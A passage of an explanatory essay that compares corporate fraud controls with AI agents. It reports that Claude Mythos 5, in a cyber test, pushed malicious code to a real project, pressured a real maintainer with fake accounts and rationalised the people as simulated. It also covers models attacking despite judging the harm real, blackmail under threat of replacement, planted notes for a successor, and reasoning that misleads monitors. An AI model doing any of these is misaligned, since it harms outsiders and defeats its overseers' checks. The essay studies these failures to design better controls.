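The most serious case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, and the company called the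 model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

During the task, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggested an innocent explanation, that the model did not realize the people were real and would have stopped if it had. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real.

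Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the innocent explanation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers had Mythos 5 write such a summary just before it submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs they let the model continue, with a simulated internet so that it couldn't harm anyone. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

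After about four pieces of information were added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked no less often, and even with all 16 additions, it went on with the attack in every run the researchers observed.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming, but the prohibition was far more effective at preventing attacks than any amount of evidence that someone would get hurt. Most managers would expect that evidence to be enough to stop a decent employee, as Mixon's readers expected it to be for Milgram's volunteers.

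When the researchers asked, Mythos 5 mostly accepted that the maintainer was real, so the new information was enough to change its answers. This weakens the objection that the model may have reasonably doubted the information because the edited summary, which still contained its plans for the attack, contradicted itself.

The same mismatch appeared in other models. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven in all, and with enough added information, every one consistently said that the attack would cause harm. All except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked anyway. Because all seven gave the same answer, interviewing them would not have helped a manager pick out the one that held back. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said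 and what they did.

The mismatch may arise because developers' training in good conduct carries over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. A question about whether an attack would be harmful resembles the questions developers have trained models to answer thoughtfully. After a model has spent hours failing at a hard problem, the tendencies that helped it finish other hard problems may influence its behavior more. Järviniemi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

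They also think the motive behind the attack was probably to complete the assigned task. If so, the motive was familiar, and a manager might well list "does anything to get the job done" among the ways an employee can go wrong. But she probably would not anticipate that the system could correctly answer a question about the harm and then act as though it had never been asked.

### Whether newer models are more restrained

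Järviniemi and colleagues next wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model faced a cybersecurity task and could attack an outsider to solve it. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going through with it |
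|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked, but Opus 5.5 deserves more trust because it mainly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mainly reasoned that it would be hard to carry out. GPT-5.5 might have attacked if doing so had been easier, and OpenAI's later, more capable models did attack more often. An employer similarly can't tell from a clerk's clean record whether he is honest or has never had a good opportunity to steal, but she usually can't read his thoughts to find out.

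Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether this is because the models have better values, because they recognise tests of their values more easily, or both. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, and its successors did so much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause of the improvement.

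The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model's reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have treated the exercise as a game and might behave better on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated, so a manager can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model believed nothing was at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence.

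### Manner and explanations

When Ruth talks to Tom about a missing payment, she might see him blush, hesitate or avoid her eye, which he can't easily prevent. An AI system has no involuntary signs of this kind. A system with a synthetic voice hesitates because it has learned to produce hesitant speech, and it could learn to produce confident speech just as well. Anthropic's experiments with emotion vectors showed that a model can be close to cheating while its text remains calm and methodical.

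This matters less than Ruth might think, because people who judge liars by their manner do hardly better than chance. The greater danger is that she will read too much into a good manner. If Tom has been patient and considerate for ten years, she has some reason to think he really is, since few people could pretend for that long. But developers train AI systems to sound patient and considerate, and a system can keep this up indefinitely. Its tone in the tenth year will be as poor a guide to what it would do under pressure as its tone on the first day.

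What a system says can be more revealing than how it says it. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, and looked in the models' answers for reasons that did not support the conclusions they had drawn. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid reason, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

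We should expect some imbalance, because the maintainer really was a person and models had plenty of good reasons to say so without resorting to bad ones. But a model that was merely confused should still have occasionally given a bad argument that the maintainer was a person. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. And it called the maintainer simulated more often the longer it worked on the task, although it found nothing to support this. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that it was probably engaged in the kind of motivated reasoning that Pachocki describes.

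If all the mistakes in an employee's expense claims are in his favour, his manager will suspect more than carelessness. The same check works on an AI system, provided the person checking has enough of its answers to compare and already knows which conclusion would suit it.

A system's account of its own misdeeds is weaker evidence. If Ruth opens a new session and asks the system why it paid an invoice on Monday, it has only the record of Monday's work to go on, unless it kept notes. It will write a plausible explanation from that record, as a colleague might after reading the same file. People also invent reasons for what they have done, but Tom at least has memories of Monday that Ruth doesn't share. Even when a system has more to go on, its account can mislead. The model that Anthropic trained to please its examiner explained its odd habits truthfully at first, but gave bland excuses after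 further training. Mythos 5, which gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, might have defended itself sincerely, in whatever sense the word applies, and still misled anyone who believed it.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Current models usually write out their reasoning, often at length, before they act or answer. This text, called the chain of thought, seems the closest thing to overhearing what Tom says to himself. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have understood the incident without it. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, Guan, Wang and colleagues report that monitoring the chain of thought has proven effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warn that changes in training or larger models could make it less effective.

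According to Pachocki, the method should work if developers reward a model only for its results and never for its reasoning, because training then does not directly encourage reasoning that conceals anything. OpenAI has tried to follow this rule since its first reasoning models. It hid the reasoning from ChatGPT's users partly to avoid pressure to make it more presentable.

But he now says that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method is "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which is hard to do without also influencing the reasoning. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning. They can increasingly do tasks without writing any reasoning down, so a reader may find no trace of how they reached a decision. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*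 (2026) reports that he expects monitoring to keep getting harder. He does not think the problems are insurmountable, and hopes developers can combine the written reasoning with measurements of a model's activations.

The AISI study shows that even an honest-looking chain of thought can be a poor guide to what a model will do. Among the runs in which a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57%, depending on the model. When the reasoning did mention harm, it often included an excuse as well. In one run, Mythos 5 noted that a real user was active in a public discussion, told itself to be careful, and then decided that the scene was "presumably staged".

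Such excuses can also mislead automated monitors, which are often other AI models that read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Anthropic investigated separate incidents in which its models had attacked outside systems during tests, and found similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues recount that the company concluded its monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the reasoning made the behaviour look justified. A monitor would do better to compare the reasoning with a record of what the model did.

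### Asking the same question again

Researchers can rerun an AI system's decision under changed conditions, which is a great advantage over studying employees. Ruth can't go back to the spring, give Tom the promotion he didn't get, and see whether he still submits false invoices. Järviniemi and colleagues could only have asked a human attacker why he did it, but they could return Mythos 5 to the moment before it submitted the code, change one thing it knew, and watch what it did, as many times as they liked. This is how they learned that believing the maintainer was simulated was not why it continued the attack.

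Repeating a test also helps distinguish a steady inclination from an accident. A single attack might have been a fluke, like one of Sonnet 4's two answers about its own disconnection, but a rate of 60% across a hundred varied scenarios could not be. When there are few runs, the rate is still quite uncertain. Three attacks in 25 runs is a rate of 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

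Researchers can question one copy of a model while another continues the task, then compare the first copy's answers with what the second does, which no employer can do with a person. We know how little Mythos 5's judgement about the harm affected its conduct only because researchers made this comparison. The same method could reveal a gap between judgement and conduct in a system that handles invoices.

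These methods work only if the system behaves in the rerun as it would in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident because it too often recognised that it was in a simulation. The problem seems to be growing in Anthropic's models too. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's figures for how often a model's internal activity suggested that it was treating an audit as a test and letting this affect a real choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The blogger objects that Anthropic says little about how the models' choices changed as a result.

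Ruth would have an easier time than AISI in one respect, because she has a drawer full of real invoices to copy. To find out how her system would respond to a supplier who asked it to split a bill, she could send it fifty such requests, worded as her suppliers would write them, with and without a reminder of the approval rule. She would learn more from the responses than from asking it once whether splitting bills is wrong.

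## Which organisational controls depend on human motives

Ruth changed the payment system because she could imagine what Tom might do. She can imagine much less of what an AI system might do, so she needs to know which of her controls work even when she cannot predict the misbehaviour. The argument's second premise is that organisations build their controls around the kinds of misbehaviour that employees commit, and its conclusion is that these controls will miss misbehaviour by AI systems.

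The rules that companies follow give the premise some support. Many companies use a 2013 framework for internal control from COSO, a joint committee of five accounting, finance and auditing bodies. Under one of its principles, managers should assess the risk of fraud by considering incentives and pressures, opportunities, and attitudes and rationalisations. FEI Daily's *Better Get Brisk Assessing Your Fraud Risk* identifies these three factors as the fraud triangle. In one of COSO's examples, 80% of a finance chief's bonus depends on the current year's revenue, and the company cuts the share to 40% so that the finance chief has less to gain from inflating revenue. If an AI system drafted the accounts, the change would not affect whatever inclinations the system had.

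Many other controls work without anyone knowing why a person misbehaves, so we have to examine each one to see how much of the conclusion follows.

### Holidays, pay, hours and leavers

Compulsory holidays give a thief's job to someone not involved in the theft for a week or two, and job rotation does so for longer. Among the organisations in ACFE's 2026 survey, those with either policy had a median loss of $65,000 and caught the fraud after 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months for the others. ACFE found a median loss of $250,000 in cases where the fraudster had refused to take holidays.

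These comparisons don't prove that the holidays caused the difference. Only 8% of the small businesses in the survey had such a policy, compared with 32% of the larger organisations, where every other control was also more common. The survey also leaves out any company where the policy deterred a potential thief.

If Ruth's AI system had been holding back invoices to reach a prime number, she wouldn't find out by sending it on leave and replacing it with another copy of the same model, because the copy would have the same habit. A different model, or a person, would probably pay them all, and Ruth would see the backlog disappear. She could also check every day, without waiting for the summer, by giving a different model the same invoices and looking only at the cases where the two disagree.

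Job rotation also breaks up partnerships between clerks and suppliers. An AI system doesn't form such partnerships, but a supplier might discover wording that gets the system to approve its invoices without questions. The supplier could keep using it until the company changed the model.

Deferred pay relies on employees' fear of losing it. Suppose Tom could steal £10,000 with a 25% chance of being caught, and losing his job would cost him £20,000. His expected loss is £5,000, so the theft looks worthwhile if he ignores his conscience and any legal penalty. Now suppose the company also holds back £30,000 of his pay until he retires, and he forfeits it if he is dismissed. His expected loss rises to 25% of £50,000, or £12,500, which is more than he would gain. An AI system has no salary to hold back, so deferred pay can't deter it.

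The threat of dismissal could make matters worse, since the prospect of replacement led several models to attempt blackmail in Anthropic's tests. But dismissal also removes the culprit, and that works for AI too. Ruth can withdraw every copy of a model in one afternoon, while she couldn't replace a whole department of dishonest clerks that quickly. She should still check the new version for the old habit, because OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins after the setting that had encouraged it was gone.

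Limits on working hours exist because tired people make mistakes. An AI system's errors depend on how much text it has accumulated, so Ruth should limit the number of invoices it handles in a session rather than its hours.

Companies also watch employees who leave with a grievance. They may check what these employees have downloaded and cut off their access early. An AI system that is about to be replaced may have no grievance, but the same precautions make sense. Ruth should cancel the system's passwords before she switches it off, and keep her plans out of any emails it can read. She should also read any notes it has left for its successor, since one OpenAI model slipped instructions of its own into such notes.

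Gossip is probably the control managers would miss most, though they may not think of it as one. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees. These tips depend on a colleague seeing something odd, caring about it and being willing to speak up. If AI systems take over most of Ruth's department, fewer people will be there to notice and report problems. Customers and suppliers, who gave about a third of the tips, will still complain when something harms them, such as an invoice left unpaid for six weeks, but they may not report a mistake that benefits them, such as a duplicate payment.

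### Two approvers and one model

Under Ruth's new rule, a clerk who adds a supplier can't approve a payment to it. This is a form of two-person approval. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) quotes advice from NIST, the American standards agency, that two-person approval reduces the risk from insiders. NIST also suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion less likely.

Two-person approval works partly because people overlook different things and have different motives. If an employee submits a false invoice because he is in debt, his debts give his colleague no reason to approve it. He would have to deceive her or offer her a share, and she might report the offer.

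If training has taught a model to treat any file with "final" in its name as reliable, two copies of it will let the same payments through without colluding.

Suppose each approver misses a bad payment 5% of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 5% of 5% of the time, or 0.25%. If their misses are correlated, the rate is

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the rate at which each approver misses bad payments and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the rate at which both would miss by coincidence. The second is the addition from whatever makes them miss the same payments. The correlation is 0 when the approvers are independent and 1 when they always miss the same payments.

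| Correlation | Both miss | Missed out of 10,000 bad payments | Share of the first approver's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 168 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 4.05% | 405 | 19% |
| 1 | 5% | 500 | 0% |

If the errors of Ruth's two approvers have a correlation of 0.8, they together miss sixteen times as many bad payments as two independent approvers would.

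The correlation between misses by AI systems that approve payments is unknown, but research on other tasks gives some idea of it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. In one comparison, a fresh session of the same Claude model found 56 of the errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both missed the same 65, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was therefore about 0.3.

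Two Claude sessions found 64 errors between them, while one Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session together found 85. Sessions of the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions of different models. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 sessions, so it may have beaten the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer.

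*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found much higher correlations when GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 questions about world events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, even though each model came from a different company. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Part of any such correlation comes from the questions, since every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. These models are also several generations old.

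More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors than weak ones did. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Adding more reviewers also may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

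If Ruth wants a second model, she should choose one that behaves differently from the first, whoever made it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), Tieman and Markou compared the writing of 38 models by measuring how well a compression program could exploit patterns that two models shared. The pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that differed least.

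A second look by the same model sometimes helps. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewing its own drafts helped OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7, perhaps because the Claude model had already caught most of its errors while writing. Separate sessions of the same model also vary a good deal in how many errors they find. In Song's experiment, the Claude model found 56 errors in one run and 29 in another.

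Because of this variation, a second copy of a model may well read correctly a figure that the first misread by accident. But if the model is steadily inclined to trust files marked "final", the second copy will be too, and for those payments the correlation is close to 1. A second copy is therefore least useful against the strange motives that the argument is about.

Ruth can also give the second approver other documents to check the invoice against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no outside specification can only check code against itself. An approver who sees only the invoice has the same limitation, but with the purchase order and a signed delivery note, they can find a false invoice even if it looks perfect.

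### Controls that work whatever the motive

When Ruth's staff compare the company's ledger with its bank statement, a missing £5,000 shows up whether Tom stole it, someone typed the wrong figure or an AI system changed the figure for a reason nobody would have guessed. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) includes a similar case. A supplier changed from monthly to quarterly bills, and the AI system that estimated unpaid expenses stopped recording the monthly cost. Nobody had foreseen the omission, but the accountants caught it in their usual month-end comparison.

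Such a comparison needs two records from different sources. If the AI system writes the ledger and also summarises the bank statement, the two may agree because they contain the same mistake. Ruth also has to choose the right records. The ledger and the bank statement would still match despite the habit of paying a prime number of invoices, so she would find it only by comparing the ledger with the suppliers' lists of what the company owed them.

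A limit on the size of each payment doesn't depend on motives either, but it may depend on people working slowly. If Tom can approve 100 payments a day of up to £5,000 each, he can't lose more than £500,000 a day. A system that approves 100 payments a minute could lose that much in a minute. Ruth therefore needs a limit on the daily total and another on the total for each supplier, which would also catch a large invoice split into small ones.

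Restrictions on access work best when they are enforced outside the model. A model may reason its way around an instruction never to pay a new supplier, but whatever it concludes, it cannot pay one through a bank login that blocks such payments. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes a separate program that checks each transaction against what the company has authorised, and points out that this check remains meaningful whether a model, a set of rules or a human-assisted system proposed the transaction. In its experiment, controls written into the prompt failed in 55.6% of the test cases and the separate program failed in none, though these rates depend on the cases and definitions used.

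Restricted access does depend on the user being unable to get around it. A locked menu may be enough to stop Tom, who can't program. The agents in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests could program, and they needed only an open internet connection to reach people outside the test. Ruth should restrict her system as if she had hired a skilled programmer to pay the invoices.

Making actions reversible helps when the other controls miss something. Ruth could hold every payment to a new supplier for two days to give herself time to cancel it. In another of COSO's cases, a software update made a contract-reading system less accurate, and the legal team returned to the old version within 24 hours. But this works only if someone notices the problem in time, and the typical fraud in ACFE's survey went undetected for a year.

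Surprise audits depend only partly on human motives. The fear of an audit can stop someone from starting a fraud, but an audit can also find one already in progress. ACFE found a median loss of $74,000 in organisations that used surprise audits and $149,000 in those that did not, and the frauds lasted 8 months instead of 16. With an AI system, Ruth can count only on detection, but she can run the audit more often than any employee would tolerate, mixing invented invoices with the real ones.

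| Control | What it relies on in people | What changes with an AI agent | What Ruth could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory holidays, job rotation | A fraud needs the same person's attention | Another copy continues the habit | Hand the work to a different model or a person |
| Deferred pay, threat of dismissal | Fear of losing money or a job | No pay to lose, and a threat may provoke resistance | Withdraw the model and test its replacement |
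| Limits on working hours | Fatigue | Errors depend on accumulated text | Limit the length of each session |
| Checks on aggrieved leavers | Resentment | Passwords and notes may outlast the system | Cancel access first, then read the notes |
| Tips from colleagues | Curiosity and conscience | Fewer people see the work | Make it easy for suppliers to complain |
| Two-person approval | Separate motives and separate mistakes | Copies share their habits | Use a different kind of approver and an outside record |
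| Surprise audits | Partly the fear of detection | Detection still works, deterrence may not | Mix test invoices with real ones |
| Reconciling accounts | No particular motive | Works if the system does not write both records | Keep the records separate |
| Spending limits | No motive, but often human slowness | Losses can mount within minutes | Limit totals as well as single payments |
| Restricted access | No motive, but often limited technical skill | The system may find a way round | Enforce the limits outside the model |
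| Reversible actions | No particular motive, but someone must notice | Still work, but there may be more to undo | Delay large or unusual payments |

The second premise is therefore only partly true, and the conclusion is too broad. It assumes that a control designed for one motive fails against another. This is true of deferred pay, but not of a reconciliation or a spending limit, which check or restrict the movement of money whatever the motive.

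The controls that still work are strongest where there is a record to compare or an amount to limit, and weaker for work that calls for judgement. If Ruth asks the system to recommend a new supplier, it could favour long proposals over short ones for years without exceeding a limit or causing a discrepancy in the ledger. She may not think to look for that bias, whereas she might have suspected a clerk of favouring his brother-in-law and would have known how to check.

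### Mistakes without warning signs

Controls also have to catch honest mistakes, and these controls depend on how people tend to make them. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders described these tendencies in a January 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know. Their mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, which is why casinos rotate their dealers. They also tend to show their ignorance, and someone who is bad at calculus will often say "I don't know".

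A manager uses these patterns to decide what to check. If Tom gets one foreign invoice wrong, his manager, Ruth, looks at his other foreign invoices. If he says he doesn't understand import tax, she gives those invoices to someone else.

Schneier and Sanders argued that the mistakes of language models lacked these patterns. A model was as likely to make a mistake on an easy subject as on a hard one, and it sounded just as confident when it was wrong. They wrote that anyone using a model for a business problem needs to "be sure it won't forget what money is", even if it has shown that it understands what makes a product profitable.

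They proposed that developers train models to make more human-like mistakes, which existing controls would catch, or that organisations build new controls for the mistakes models do make. Training could, for example, penalise unintelligible errors more heavily than ordinary ones. One new control is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers. A person would find the repetition annoying, but this isn't a problem with a model.

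Newer models have weakened part of this account. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten programming agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests, in which each new request required the agent to build on code it had already written. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed the same 16% of the chains, and none completed another 16%. If the agents had failed independently of one another, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group. Agents also failed about twice as often on requests that built on broken code as on those that built on sound code.

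AI mistakes can cluster, so when Ruth finds an error, she has reason to look harder at the work around it. But the clusters don't necessarily fall where a person would expect. If every model fails on the same requests, a second model will be less help with those requests.

AI agents still don't show when they don't know something. The agents reported a request as complete once their own tests had passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains of requests when left alone. This rose to 59% when, after each failed request, they learned from an outside check only that something was wrong and had one chance to fix it. The improvement was modest, but the mistakes they fixed no longer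 harmed later requests.

If a clerk never said "I don't know", Ruth would worry and check more of his work. She should do the same with the system, and choose what to check by how serious an error would be rather than by how unsure the system sounds.

### Testing in place of shared psychology

Most of what Ruth expects of Tom comes from what she knows about people, rather than from watching him. She has seen him handle a few hundred invoices honestly, and she assumes he would be as honest with an invoice in French or on blue paper, because she knows that such details don't make a clerk steal. She can't assume this about an AI system, so she has to test it.

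Suppose that the system fails on a share *f* of occasions. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, Ruth can set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials with no failures, Ruth can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, she would need about three million trials without a failure. If the system failed once in the 1,000 trials, the limit would rise to about 0.47%.

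The rule covers only situations like those in the test. Suppose the system behaves badly whenever an invoice comes from a fishmonger, and one invoice in 2,000 does. A random sample of 1,000 invoices has a 61% chance of containing none of them, so the system would probably pass. About 500 of the next million invoices would come from fishmongers. If Ruth took her sample in a month when the fishmongers were closed, the system would certainly pass.

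The trials must also be independent. Ruth learns little more from a thousand copies of one invoice than from a single copy, and a system that recognises when it is being tested may behave well in every trial. *n* returns to zero when the developer releases a new version.

Ruth can easily run 1,000 trials overnight, changing one detail at a time, but she lacks a good list of details to change. For employees, she can draw that list from the psychology she shares with them and from decades of fraud cases, whereas for AI systems she would have to build it from incidents other people have had with them.

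### Models as insider risks

Some of the people who sell AI systems now advise companies not to rely on trust in those systems. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), recommends that companies treat every model like a powerful employee who might do damage. He recommends this because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, not because he assumes that models are malicious.

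His main proposal is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The controls on what a model can access and do should sit outside the model, following a 1970s principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. An authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task. Companies should continuously test the whole system, including how it handles failures and attacks, and tell others when something goes wrong.

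Nadella's advice fits the evidence well because it borrows only part of what companies do about human insiders. Companies also look for debts, grievances and sudden wealth, and try to work out who might have a reason to cause harm. Nadella leaves that out and keeps identity checks, limited privileges, records and containment, none of which require anyone to guess a motive. Microsoft sells security software as well as AI, so he has an interest in the advice, but the case for it doesn't depend on trusting him.

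He calls for a mixture of models so that no single model is responsible for checking its own work. This is sensible, but it offers less protection than it seems to, because models from different companies often fail on the same questions. He also warns that if one model watches another, a company may end up with what he calls nested black boxes, none of which anyone understands.

Copies of a model are also more likely than employees to fail together. A company's 100 clerks are unlikely all to go wrong on the same day, but if an update gives a model a bad habit, every copy acquires it at once. A company running 100 copies of one model therefore has something closer to one insider than to 100, so Ruth needs limits on what all the copies together can do.

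She also can't learn from containment whether the system is doing its permitted work properly. It must be able to pay suppliers, and within that authority it can pay the wrong one, pay late or leave a problem out of its report. She can find out what it did from its records if she knows what to look for.

### COSO's guidance for generative AI

COSO's 2026 guidance applies its 2013 framework to AI systems that generate text, code and other content. According to KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026), the guidance supports the framework but does not have its authority. But auditors know the framework well, so the guidance is a good sign of what companies will ask for.

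Most of its practical advice applies whatever motives a system has. Companies should treat the system's output as claims that need evidence. No one who can change its settings should also be able to approve its output. A system should post transactions automatically only above a tested level of confidence, and several people should have to agree before anyone changes that level. Staff should periodically redo reconciliations by hand. Companies should be able to return to the previous version, and should test again when the supplier updates the model.

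The confidence threshold helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and Ruth would have to test that on her own invoices. The guidance also recommends comparing the outputs of "independent" models, but independent models are hard to find. It relies heavily on human reviewers too, and warns that they may come to trust the system too much. Someone who has approved 500 correct invoices in a row will probably read the next one less closely.

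The parts about misconduct are still written for people. The principle on accountability calls for performance reviews, retraining and consequences for those who misuse AI systems or supervise them negligently. This is reasonable, because only Ruth, not her system, can be held responsible. But these measures influence the system only through her, and she can't correct its habits if she doesn't know about them.

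The gap is clearer in the principle on fraud. The 2013 version covered the pressures on staff and the excuses they might make. The 2026 guidance adds the ways people inside or outside the company could exploit forged videos, synthetic records and prompts that manipulate a model. It also warns that AI agents may have too much freedom to act. But in these cases AI is mainly a tool for someone else's fraud or a weakness they could exploit. The guidance doesn't cover pressures on the AI system itself.

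Ruth could ask the developer what it rewarded the model for in training, which unwanted habits it found, and what the model did in tests when it could not finish a task honestly. She asks a new clerk's last employer for much the same information, but the developer, unlike most former employers, has a commercial interest in how it answers.
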